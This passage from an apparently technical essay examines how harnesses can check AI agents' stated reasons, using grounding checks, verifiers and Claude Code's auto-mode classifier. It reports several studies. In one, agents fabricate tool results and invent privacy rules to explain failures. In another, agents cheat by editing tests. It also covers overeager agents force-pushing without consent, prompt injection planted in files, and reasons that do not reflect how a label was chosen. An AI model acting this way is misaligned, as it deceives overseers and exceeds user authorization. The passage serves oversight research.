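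Wrong rejections in the code-review study fell sharply when the check used evidence from outside the model's explanation. Whenever a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, a filter ran both versions on tests. It overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix made no relevant difference or broke something. Averaged over the five models, wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on one benchmark and from 69.0% to 28.9% on another. But the filter used the benchmarks' own tests, which largely define what counts as correct there, and an agent about to delete a folder seldom has such tests.

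### Translating the reasons into logic

A stricter method uses a proof instead of the judge's impression. A model translates the reason into formal logic, and a programmer encodes the label's definition. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checks whether the label follows from both.

For the folder f, the call could be defined as "cleanup" exactly when the agent created every item the call removes and all of those items are temporary. The agent's reason becomes three statements: the agent created f, f was for a test, and the agent no longer needs f. The solver also needs background facts that the agent didn't state, such as that anything made for a test and no longer needed is temporary, and that deleting a folder removes everything in it.

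The solver first checks that these formulas can all be true together, because contradictory premises would prove any label. It then adds the statement that the call is not "cleanup". If the formulas can no longer all be true, the reason entails the label. Otherwise, the solver replaces that statement with one that the call is "cleanup". If the formulas cannot all be true with this new statement, the reason contradicts the label; if they can, the reason leaves the label open. These three outcomes correspond to the judge's three verdicts, except that "consistent" now requires a proof.

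The good sentence about the test folder fails this standard. The solver can find a situation in which every statement in the reason is true but the label is wrong, because the folder contains a file that the agent did not create, as in the earlier case where the user had saved some notes there. The strict check rejects a reason that most people would accept, but it identifies the missing fact, which a harness may be able to look up. If the designer instead adds the premise that an agent's folders contain only its own files, the proof succeeds and the check lets the agent delete the user's notes.

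The reliability of the solver's answer depends on whether the formulas are accurate. A model might translate "I created this folder" as a claim about the folder and its contents, which would accidentally supply the missing fact. It might also add a convenient assumption, such as that everything in the temporary directory belongs to the agent. The programmer can also make mistakes in the definition. If the programmer specifies that a "cleanup" call removes only the agent's own temporary items, but not that every call that does this is "cleanup", the solver can never prove the label and will leave every sound case undecided.

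Well-formed mistranslations are a serious risk. In the planning benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, GPT-4o's translations were nearly always well formed but usually had the wrong meaning. A sentence about a folder is simpler than a planning problem, but a solver still cannot detect when a formula differs in meaning from the original sentence. Translations of the definitions are easier for people to check than translations of the reasons. A programmer can encode the seven definitions once and test them on known cases, but the reasons are different on every call, so a model has to translate them while the agent waits.

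A designer could replace the free-text field for reasons with specific fields, such as who created the item, why, and whether anyone else has added to it. Code could then apply the definition directly to the answers, without anyone having to translate the reasons first. The answers could still be false, and the form would have no place for a consideration the designer had not foreseen.

### What the hardness proof implies

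Ambiguous words are a further difficulty because a translator has to choose one meaning for each. "Previous dose" could become 15 mg or 20 mg, and a solver would draw valid conclusions from either. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) proves a result about choosing such meanings consistently. Given n ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and a list of constraints on which meanings can go together, the problem is to decide whether some choice of meanings satisfies every constraint.

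In Young's example, an AI system must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" can mean providing what users request or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. There are two constraints. A system that provides what users request must be able to record conversations, and a system that corrects misconceptions must take "helpful" to mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy both constraints, so the three requirements can be met together. Each additional term with two meanings doubles the number of combinations.

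Young proves that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed choice of meanings quickly by going through the constraints one at a time, but no known method always finds a valid choice quickly. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of three-part clauses. Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term, its two truth values into the term's two meanings, and each clause into a constraint. A fast method for choosing meanings would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

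The self-verification result applies to any checker, because its construction doesn't depend on a system checking itself. A separate judge or solver would face the same worst case. The result gives designers a reason to avoid long rulebooks whose terms constrain one another. Young recommends modular rules with little overlap, so that settling one term leads directly to the next without a search through every combination.

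Checking a label against a reason may still be practical despite the hardness result, which concerns how the worst case grows as terms are added. A definition of "cleanup" with three ambiguous words, each with two meanings, has only eight readings. Young suggests that a system which answers complex questions of interpretation within an acceptable time cannot be verifying them completely, but a small or easy instance can be solved completely in very little time. Young replies to a similar objection that safety depends on the worst case, because an adversary will search for hard instances. That is a fair point about a system that must interpret whatever text it receives. In a harness, however, the operator writes the definitions and can limit the length of a reason, so an adversary has much less room to make the problem large.

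The proof also does not cover accuracy. A solver may finish immediately and still give the wrong answer because the constraints misstate what the words mean. For short reasons and a fixed list of labels, mistranslation is much more likely to cause failure than computing time.

Young also describes a problem closer to what a gate needs, which is checking whether all the acceptable readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. Young conjectures, without a proof, that this is harder than finding one acceptable reading, but a program can still try every reading when there are few terms. Suppose the agent made the folder and the user later edited one of the agent's files in it. The file counts as one that "the agent created" if the phrase refers to who first made it, but perhaps not if it refers to who wrote the present contents, so the readings can disagree on whether deleting it is "cleanup".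 Young recommends that the system stop or ask a person in such cases, since either reading could go against what the rule's author intended.

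## Whether the stated reasons are true of the case

A support check accepts "I created this folder for a test and no longer need it" as a reason for "cleanup", whether or not the agent created the folder. Suppose the agent had never worked on the project before this session, and the folder is on the list of project files that the harness recorded when the session began. Then the agent cannot have created the folder, and its stated reason is false.

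A reason is grounded if its statements are true of the case. A checker can judge this only from records, such as the log of tool calls, their results and the current state of the files, so its verdict can be no more reliable than those records.

### Checking a reason claim by claim

One sentence can contain several claims that need different evidence, so a checker first has to split it. The sentence about the folder contains three claims: the agent created the folder, it did so for a test, and it no longer needs it. The list of files contradicts the first claim, and the second cannot be true unless the first is. The third depends on the agent's plans, which neither the list nor the log contains.

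The checker therefore needs a verdict for claims that the records leave open. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) defines such verdicts using the set of states that could have produced what an agent observed. For a harness, let σ be the set of all histories compatible with its records, and φ the set of histories in which a claim is true. The claim is:

- supported if σ ⊆ φ, so that it is true in every history the records allow;
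- contradicted if σ ∩ φ = ∅, so that it is true in none of them;
- undetermined otherwise.

The definition also covers claims that a sentence presupposes. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation under a certain name, and a search finds two. The request presupposes that there is only one such reservation, which the search contradicts. Similarly, "I no longer need my test folder" presupposes that the folder is the agent's. A checker that lists only explicit claims would miss this presupposition, which is the claim that matters.

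Accurate new records can only shrink σ. They may settle an undetermined claim, but they never reverse a settled one. For example, suppose the agent had worked on the project in earlier sessions. The list of files alone would leave the claim "I created this folder" undetermined, but the older logs might settle it.

A single log entry can contradict a claim of absence, such as "nobody else has put files in this folder", but finding no such entry supports the claim only if the log would have captured every addition. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) makes this requirement part of its verdicts and illustrates it with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, an authorization server recorded the approval, and four seconds later the mail gateway recorded the delivery of the same attachment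 to the same recipient. For another, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat interface, and the server has no matching approval, which contradicts the firm's claim if the server's log is complete. For a third, the server's log for that hour is lost, so the verdict is "undecidable" and the auditor names the missing record.

Who writes a record also matters. In the firm's case, a note in the folder reading "scratch files, safe to delete" is poor evidence if the agent wrote it. Bobadilla and colleagues have the harness write its journal outside the agent's workspace, so the model can't edit the observations that a checker later compares with the model's claims.

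### Which records settle which claims

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, study programs that grade an agent's finished run against a list of criteria. They sort the criteria into seven classes by the hardest evidence each one needs. The same classes fit the claims an agent might make in a reason:

| Class | Example of a claim | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
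| Final state | "The folder contains only log files" | The files |
| Final response | "My closing message mentions the deletion" | The text of the message |
| Tool identity | "I ran the test suite" | The history of tool calls |
| Order of events | "I ran the tests after my last edit" | The history, in order |
| Action that leaves no residue | "I looked up the owner" | The history, since a lookup changes no file |
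| Claim against reality | "I told the user that I had made a backup, and I had" | The message, compared with the history or the files |
| Origin of a value | "The total comes from the account data" | The history, traced back to where the value came from |

If an agent states "I created this folder" as a reason, inspecting the disk can confirm that the folder exists but often not who created it, because many agents work under the user's own account.

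Sanayei and colleagues built a verifier, Sauron, in which one model searches the files and the history and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate step fetches that source. Ordinary code checks exact claims, such as whether a stored savings goal is $20,000. A separate model call checks other claims using only the claim and the cited passage, so the searching model's earlier reasoning cannot affect the check. In one episode, a user asked an agent to track February's spending and update a report, and the agent replied that it had done so. The saved report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved gave $1,832.48. A checker can find this error only by tracing the figure back to the data, because nothing in the report looks wrong by itself.

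Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron and four existing verifiers on 100 episodes in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant. People had judged 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. Of these, 2,175 concerned outcomes, meaning the final state or the final response, and 411 concerned process, which covers the other five classes. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the criteria that a verifier marks unmet really are unmet, and how many of the truly unmet ones it marks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, the scores were:

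| Verifier | Evidence besides the final response | F1, process | F1, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and history | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and history | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Averaged over eight underlying models, Sauron also led Gandalf by more on process (0.94 against 0.87) than on outcome (0.93 against 0.92). Access to the history is not enough, though, since Agent-as-a-Judge had it and did much worse.

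Gandalf's 0.90 on process criteria is surprisingly high for a verifier that never sees the process. Sanayei and colleagues suggest that some actions leave evidence in the final state and that Gandalf can infer others from the agent's reply. That inference works only if the reply is honest. In a second test, they added faults to recorded runs, such as a claim to have taken an action that never happened, and paired each faulty version with a clean one. Gandalf was right on 52% of the faulty versions and wrong on 43% of the clean ones, which is little better than guessing. With the full history, it was right on 74% of the faulty versions and wrong on 7% of the clean ones. Sauron's figures were 97% and 2%.

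The altered runs are the better guide to checking reasons, because a reason is also the agent's own account of its work. But the same team designed both the faults and the verifier, and it acknowledges that the test does not show how well Sauron would perform against an agent trained to exploit it. Sauron also examined finished runs, whereas a gate has only the history up to the pending call.

Sauron disagreed with the human annotators on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than about the facts. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. The report said "May 22", which the annotators accepted and Sauron did not. A harness with good records would probably have the same problem with its label definitions. It might be unclear, for instance, whether a folder that the agent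 copied counts as one it "created".

### When the record itself is wrong

A reason can match the log and still be false if a tool returned a wrong result. In *RSure-Agent*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,229 runs of agents that analyze satellite and aerial images. Depending on the benchmark, 22.7% to 41.3% of the tasks that relied on tool results contained a wrong result even though the tool had reported no error. In one task, an agent had to measure the area that small vehicles covered. The tool's outline of the vehicles included a swimming pool, so the log recorded a wrong area, 506.626 square meters.

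Their system, RSure-Agent, checks each result before the agent can reason from it. Deterministic rules first check that the tool reported success and returned every required field, that the coordinates and statistics are valid, and that the call does not repeat an earlier one. If a result fails any of these checks, the agent receives a diagnosis and no model is involved. Results that pass go to a model, which compares them with the image and the tool's intermediate data but does not see the agent's reasoning. The model also receives a reliability score, based on how often the same tool setup had contributed to correct answers on similar tasks. It then accepts the result, requests more evidence or rejects it.

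The vehicle measurement passed the rules because it was well formed. The model detected the pool and rejected the measurement. A corrected outline gave 34.170 square meters, within the accepted range of 29.40 to 35.94.

With GPT-5 as the underlying model, the gains in final-answer accuracy were modest:

| Configuration | ThinkGeo | EarthBench | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 21.1% | 64.9% | 26.4% |
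| Rules and model | 22.5% | 66.9% | 29.7% |
| Rules, model and reliability score | 23.6% | 68.1% | 31.4% |

The experiment turned on the rules and the model together, so it does not show how much the model adds to the rules. The vehicle case shows that a model can catch an error the rules miss, but not how often it does. Many errors also got past both stages. Among tasks that contained a wrong result, the error led to a wrong final answer in 93.4% to 96.8% without checks and still did in 69.6% to 75.5% with the full system.

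### Blaming a rule that does not exist

Sometimes the log contains good evidence of a failure, but the agent gives a false explanation for it. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models 30 routine business requests, such as looking up a customer's orders, and made the tools fail silently. Every tool reported success but returned an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code, or a record containing only an identifier. Of the 480 runs, 84 ended in errors, mostly because the agent kept retrying until it reached its step limit.

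A judge model sorted the other 396 responses. In 43.2%, the agent honestly reported a technical failure. In 56.6%, it treated the useless result as real information, which Singh calls fabrication. In one response (0.25%), it invented a restriction to explain the failure. Fabrication was the most common response to each of the four types of failure. The two GPT models fabricated most often when they received the error code, while the null value led to the most honest reports and the one invented restriction. The error code also caused 37 of the 84 failed runs, so its results are based on fewer responses.

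Singh then repeated the experiment with an instruction to prioritize privacy and not to share confidential information. The agents now blamed a policy or privacy rule in 15 of 380 valid responses (3.95%), nine of them involving the medical records tool. For example, when a user asked for a patient's allergies, an agent replied that privacy and security protocols prevented it from accessing medical records.

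Suppose a harness required an agent to label every request it could not complete as either "tool failure" or "blocked by policy". This agent would presumably choose "blocked by policy". The operator would think that a safeguard had worked, and nobody would repair the tool. The label would pass a support check, because a privacy rule is an excellent reason for it. But the log shows that the tool accepted the request and returned no data. The added instruction makes the case less clear-cut, since the prompt now contains a real rule about confidential information, but that rule did not stop this lookup.

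The fabrication figure probably overstates how often the agents contradicted the record. Singh counts "no transactions found" as fabrication when the tool returned an empty list, but the tool would also return an empty list for an account with no transactions. The claim is therefore undetermined under the definition above.

To validate the judge, a person first reviewed 30 responses with the judge's labels in view and agreed with all of them, but none of the 30 contained an invented rule. The person then labeled 32 responses without seeing the judge's labels: the 16 from both experiments in which the judge had found an invented rule, and 16 others. The person's labels matched the judge's on 29 of the 32 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and the person confirmed 15 of the 16 invented rules.

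The judge is therefore usually right when it reports an invented rule, but it may miss others. The person found one invented rule among the eight responses in the batch that the judge had labelled honest. One case is far too few to estimate a miss rate, but the judge labelled about 171 responses honest in the first experiment alone, so even a low rate would greatly increase the count of invented rules. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3) date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

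Singh proposes a check that takes less compute. It flags a response if the tool returned nothing usable and the response contains words such as "privacy" or "not authorized". In the first experiment, it raised no false alarms but missed the only real case, in which the agent had blamed the limits of its functions instead.

### Claims that no record settles

The command "pytest -q" runs a project's tests. Only the agent's purpose determines whether a call to it is "test-hypothesis" or "verify", and that purpose is not in the log or the files.

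Such labels are common. Among the shell calls that Bobadilla and colleagues recorded, the models labelled 1,442 "collect-info", 1,337 "test-hypothesis" and 798 "verify". The order of calls does little to distinguish these types. One of the two models followed 73% of its "change-state" calls immediately with either "test-hypothesis" or "verify", so a test run just after an edit could be either. If the agent then edits the same code again, its work was evidently unfinished, but it may have believed otherwise when it ran the test. A gate also has to act before any such edit happens.

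Predictions and claims about the user's wishes are similarly hard to check. "Deleting this folder won't break the build" is a prediction, which the harness could test in an isolated copy but cannot look up. Only the user can settle whether "The user would want this removed" is true. Even a recorded approval has limits, because Zhao and colleagues hold that complete records still don't establish what the approver understood or intended.

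A harness therefore needs a rule for undetermined claims. When Sauron cannot settle a criterion, it marks the criterion unmet and notes that evidence is missing. A gate that did the same for every claim in a reason would block each "cleanup" call whose reason included "I no longer need it". A more workable rule would require support only for claims that the label depends on and that the records can settle, such as who created the folder. For other claims, *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* suggests that an agent may act on a claim it cannot settle by looking if the user has answered the question, or if the agent has disclosed its doubt while the act can still be undone. The harness could ask the user about the folder, or move it to a recoverable location and report the move.

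An agent's stated reasons sometimes reveal an intention that can't be seen in its effects. Bobadilla and colleagues gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. The agents cheated in 49 of 400 runs. The observed effects contradicted the declared type in only three of these, partly because the agents usually edited files with tools whose type the harness assigns. Two human raters found that the stated reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 runs, including those three. In three of the other five, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described a problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." That reason may well have been true, because the benchmark's designers had made the tests wrong on purpose. If so, a grounding check would pass it, since it makes no claim about the edit.

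## Judging the case without the stated reasoning

A harness can also have a second model judge the action without seeing the agent's stated reason. For the request to delete a folder, this judge would read the user's instructions and the agent's earlier commands, but not the sentence "I created this folder for a test and no longer need it." A false or irrelevant reason then can't mislead the judge, but the judge also loses any useful information it contained.

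### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented system of this kind is auto mode, a setting in Claude Code. Anthropic presented it in March 2026 as a replacement for most user approval requests. Users were accepting 93% of those requests, and many had probably stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acts as a classifier that decides whether an action may run. File reads, searches and edits inside the project skip the classifier, but it judges most shell commands, which would normally include a command to delete a folder.

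The classifier receives the user's messages and the executable part of the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its calls, and the tool results. The epistemic agent's reason field would presumably count as such a description, so the classifier would judge the deletion without it. The classifier's prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, with some exceptions, and includes an instruction to check whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize the agent to delete a batch of branches.

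Anthropic withholds the agent's prose because a persuasive rationalization could lead the classifier to a wrong decision. One of its examples, "this target is definitely agent-owned," is nearly the same claim as the sentence about the test folder. Tool results are a separate danger because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's stored credentials to an outside address. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user did not ask for it.

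The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where something came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. In the folder case, its input included an earlier command that created the folder, but not a file listing showing that the folder existed before the agent started.

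Anthropic tried other inputs on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results lowered performance. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the decision. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that the user had clearly requested.

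These comparisons are only weak evidence for withholding the reasons. Anthropic gives no figures for them, and it reports the harm from messages and tool results together, so the tool results may have caused most of it. A direct test would add only the agent's reasons.

### What the second stage adds

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same input goes through the model again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on real calls by its employees, on real overeager actions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

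| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | False negatives, 52 overeager actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage re-examines only flagged actions, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage allowed. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage had caught.

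The same calculation as for READER's rationales gives a rough idea of what the classifier's approval is worth. An approval multiplies the odds that an action is acceptable by

P(approved | acceptable) / P(approved | dangerous) = 0.996 / 0.17 ≈ 5.9.

The corresponding figure for READER was 1.02. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but judging the action here is much more informative than checking whether a rationale fitted its label was in READER.

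The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The test set also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Even a small error rate per call matters more as calls accumulate over a session.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of the code. The agent's explanation probably would not have helped, because an overeager agent would likely cite the same message as permission.

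### Comparison with human approvers

A judge that misses one dangerous action in six may still do better than the people it replaces. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

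Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

The study shows that habitual approval is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show how well careful reviewers would do. The testers weren't risking projects of their own, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands each side blocked. In its March report, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

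Evidence from real use is consistent with this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users generally chose their own mode. Neither comparison included a classifier that received the agent's reasons, so neither isolates the effect of withholding them.

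Anthropic later gave the classifier more evidence without giving it the agent's prose. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the ones that succeeded. Anthropic mainly responded by supplying facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier now also receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. Its miss rate across Apollo's shared and held-out attacks fell from 12% to 7%. For the folder, the equivalent would be giving the judge the harness's own record of which files existed when the session began.

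### Labels from the case alone

Auto mode's second stage writes out its own reasoning but never reads the agent's. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested whether a judge needs to reason at all, using guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and replies for harmful content. Na trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that returns only labels, on 127,465 examples. It reached an average F1 of 82.90 out of 100 on public benchmarks, compared with 82.05 for GuardReasoner-1B, which has about three times as many parameters and writes out its reasoning before its verdict. LeanGuard used about a hundredth of the computation.

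The two models differ in design as well as in whether they reason, so Na also trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same examples. It scored 81.35 when trained to write reasoning before its verdict and 81.42 when trained to give the verdict alone. Regenerating GuardReasoner's reasoning changed its majority verdict on only 5.08% of inputs.

LeanGuard's advantage was larger at the low false-positive rates that a gate needs. When each model's threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%.

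These results may not apply to agents' actions. Most of the benchmark items are short and require a single judgment, such as whether a request is harmful. Na expects reasoning to help when a policy has several steps, when rules combine, or when the judge has to look something up. Deciding whether "clean up the PR" permits a force-push is closer to those cases. Anthropic's figures don't show whether reasoning helps there, because its two stages differ both in whether the model reasons and in how strongly the prompt favors blocking.

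*Agentic generation of verifiable rules for deterministic, self-expanding reaction classification* (Armstrong, Dobbelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for classifying chemical reactions with thousands of labels. One model assigns groups of similar reactions to classes, and another audits the assignments. The auditor receives the reactions and the proposed class, but not the first model's reasoning, which the designers believe would bias it toward the original answer. If the auditor rejects only the specific class, a further model proposes a new one. If it also rejects the broad category, the system excludes the group from further processing.

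Armstrong and colleagues did not compare this auditor with one that read the reasoning, so the benefit of withholding it is unknown. The auditor still sees the proposed class, which may influence its verdict. A stricter design would have the auditor choose a class without seeing the proposed one and have code compare the two.

In this setting, the auditor loses little by not seeing the reasoning. At the middle levels of the classification, the class must follow from the starting materials and products alone, which the auditor already has. In contrast, an auditor who sees only the command to delete a folder can't tell who created the folder.

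### Clues in the reasons

A judge that never reads an agent's reasons will miss any clues they give about the agent's errors. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) looked for such clues in the explanations models gave when labelling what teachers say in mathematics lessons. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, chose among six types of teaching move, such as "restating" a student's words or "pressing for reasoning", and wrote a short explanation for each label. The team compared the resulting 30,300 labels with those of trained educators.

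The team then trained simple classifiers to predict whether a label was correct from the words of the explanation alone, without the lesson. The best one reached an F1 of 0.83 on 6,110 held-out explanations, with a precision of 0.807 and a recall of 0.854. These scores appear to measure how well it identified correct labels, since the team describes high recall as protection against discarding valid ones. If so, the reported accuracy of 81.1% implies that about 54% of the labels were correct and that the classifier rejected about 76% of the wrong ones. Accepting every label would have scored an F1 of about 0.70. The odds of being correct were about 3.6 times higher for labels the classifier accepted than for labels overall.

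Part of the signal is whether the explanation supports the label. Words such as "verbatim" and "exactly" marked correct uses of the label "restating", while "clarify" and "rephrase" marked incorrect ones. A support check with a precise definition of restating should reject one of the incorrect explanations, "The teacher repeats a key part for clarification, changing the words."

Explanations for wrong labels also tended to be longer and contain more hedging, while those for correct labels tended to contain more words such as "because". It is easy to read too much into these stylistic clues. Ahtisham and colleagues cite a wrong explanation containing "might not be" as an example of hedging, but the phrase describes a measurement in the student's question, not the model's confidence in its label. The same sentence of the explanation also contains "because".

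The classifier may also have learned shortcuts. An explanation often reveals its label, so the classifier could rely on which labels models misuse most. Separate classifiers for each label avoid this problem. They did well on "pressing for accuracy" (F1 of 0.86) and "restating" (0.78), but poorly on "pressing for reasoning" (0.48) and "getting students to relate" to one another's ideas (0.46). The last two require more inference about what the teacher is doing.

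The clues also depend on the model that writes the explanation. The best classifier scored above 0.85 on explanations from GPT-5 and o3 but 0.75 on those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues warn that the difference between good and bad explanations may shrink as models write more fluently. They also did not test whether the explanations help a judge that can also read the lesson, which a harness designer would need to know.

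### Does a checker need the reasons?

There is a general argument that checking an agent's reasoning is pointless. If a checker can find the right label by itself, it does not need the reasoning. If it can't, it has no way to tell good reasoning from bad.

The argument mostly holds when the checker can find the label and the harness needs nothing else, because the harness can then use the checker's label and ignore the agent's. But an operator may also want to know what the agent is trying to do. In Bobadilla and colleagues' experiments, the stated reasons usually disclosed cheating that the observed effects did not reveal. Anthropic likewise regards checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary. Checking actions can stop a model that conceals its motives, and checking reasoning can expose a model whose actions look harmless.

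Even if a checker could find the label on its own, using the agent's stated reason may save work. If the agent writes that it created the folder in its twelfth command, the checker can look up that command without searching the whole log. If the claim is false, the lookup will show that.

The argument is weaker when the checker cannot find the label, because it relies on checking being as hard as solving. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) show in *Solving Versus Verifying* that the two can differ in difficulty. They took 91 tax cases and produced 108 variants with contradictory facts. In one, a married couple files both jointly and separately in 2017. Six models had to calculate the tax or return no answer. In a separate call, the same models had to report whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, without calculating anything.

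The four models that were accurate on the original cases withheld an answer on only 0% to 15% of the contradictory ones. On 63% to 76%, they gave the answer to the original case, as if the added fact were not there. When asked to check the facts, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini calculated $6,621 for the couple, but identified the conflict between filing jointly and filing separately when asked to check the facts.

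The other two models are a more direct counterexample, because they could check cases of a kind they usually couldn't solve. GPT-5.2 calculated the tax to within 10% on 29.7% of the original cases, yet it flagged 68.5% of the contradictions and none of the original cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 calculated the tax that accurately on 17.9% of the original cases, but it flagged 77.2% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the original cases. The calculation may have been unusually hard for these models because they had to answer with a single number and did not reason first.

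Asking for the same calculation several times was much less effective. Among the four accurate models, disagreement between three attempts revealed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. A harness designer should therefore ask the judge a specific question about the evidence, such as whether anything in the log conflicts with the claim that the agent created the folder, because another model that simply labels the call again may miss the same thing.

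The checking calls were reliable only for detecting strict contradictions. The models wrongly reported a contradiction in at most 5.5% of the original cases, but they reported missing facts in 80% of them. The four accurate models flagged at least 94.7% of conflicts over filing status, but only 30% to 59% of conflicts between having a child and having no dependents. Those two statements can both be true, because a child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions.

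Sadowski and Chudziak used the same model for both tasks, so the same blind spots could affect both. The cases in their tax study also contained no argument that the facts were consistent, whereas an agent's stated reason is an argument for its label. The study therefore does not show how well a model can check a claim while reading an argument for accepting it.

A harness could reduce that risk by separating the claims from the argument, much as Sanayei and colleagues' Sauron does for finished runs. For the folder, the harness would extract the claim "the agent created this folder", find the relevant record, and send the judge only the claim and the record. The harness would still use the agent's reason to determine what to verify, but the wording of that reason would be unlikely to influence the verdict.

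Such a judge still could not confirm labels that depend on the agent's intention, such as "verify" and "test-hypothesis". Auto mode avoids this problem by checking what a command would do and whether the user authorized it. An operator can do the same by basing approval rules on facts the harness can establish and using intention labels only in the journal.

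## Whether the reasoning produced the label

A reason can pass both a support check and a grounding check without having influenced the choice of label. In one version of the folder case, the model gave a true and relevant reason for "cleanup", but chose that label because several "change-state" calls had stalled waiting for approval.

Such a reason is not faithful, because it doesn't reflect what led the model to the label. Faithfulness depends on the model's computation, which a reader of the reason can't see, so even a fit as close as that of READER's rationales doesn't establish it. A false reason can also be faithful. If the agent mistook a colleague's folder for its own and chose "cleanup" on that basis, "I created this folder for a test" accurately reports the mistaken belief behind the label, and the operator can use it to see what to fix.

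A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece can depend only on what came before. If the model writes the label before the reason, the written reason cannot have caused the label, though it may still accurately report grounds that the model used without writing them down. If the reason comes first, it may also have influenced the label. Tests of faithfulness therefore check both whether the written reason affected the label and whether it accurately reports the grounds the model used.

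### Hints and edits

Two papers introduced the tests that much of the later work builds on. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) changed prompts in ways that should have made no difference, such as adding an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted toward the suggestion, but their explanations did not mention it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the model's reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks.

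An engineer could apply the hint test to the agent by changing the log to show that a colleague made the folder, then running the step with and without the approval rule. If the model writes "cleanup" only when the rule is in force, and its reasons never mention the rule, then the reasons omit something that affects the label.

The editing test leaves the log unchanged, replaces the model's written reason with "This folder was here before I started," and has the model choose the label again. If it still chooses "cleanup", the written reason may have had no effect on the label. But the model may also have kept the correct label because the log contradicts the new sentence.

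One rerun is weak evidence because a model's output is partly random. Even with 20 reruns of each version, only a large change would be detectable. If about half the reruns of each version give a particular label, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Each additional rerun requires another model call.

### Three properties and their measures

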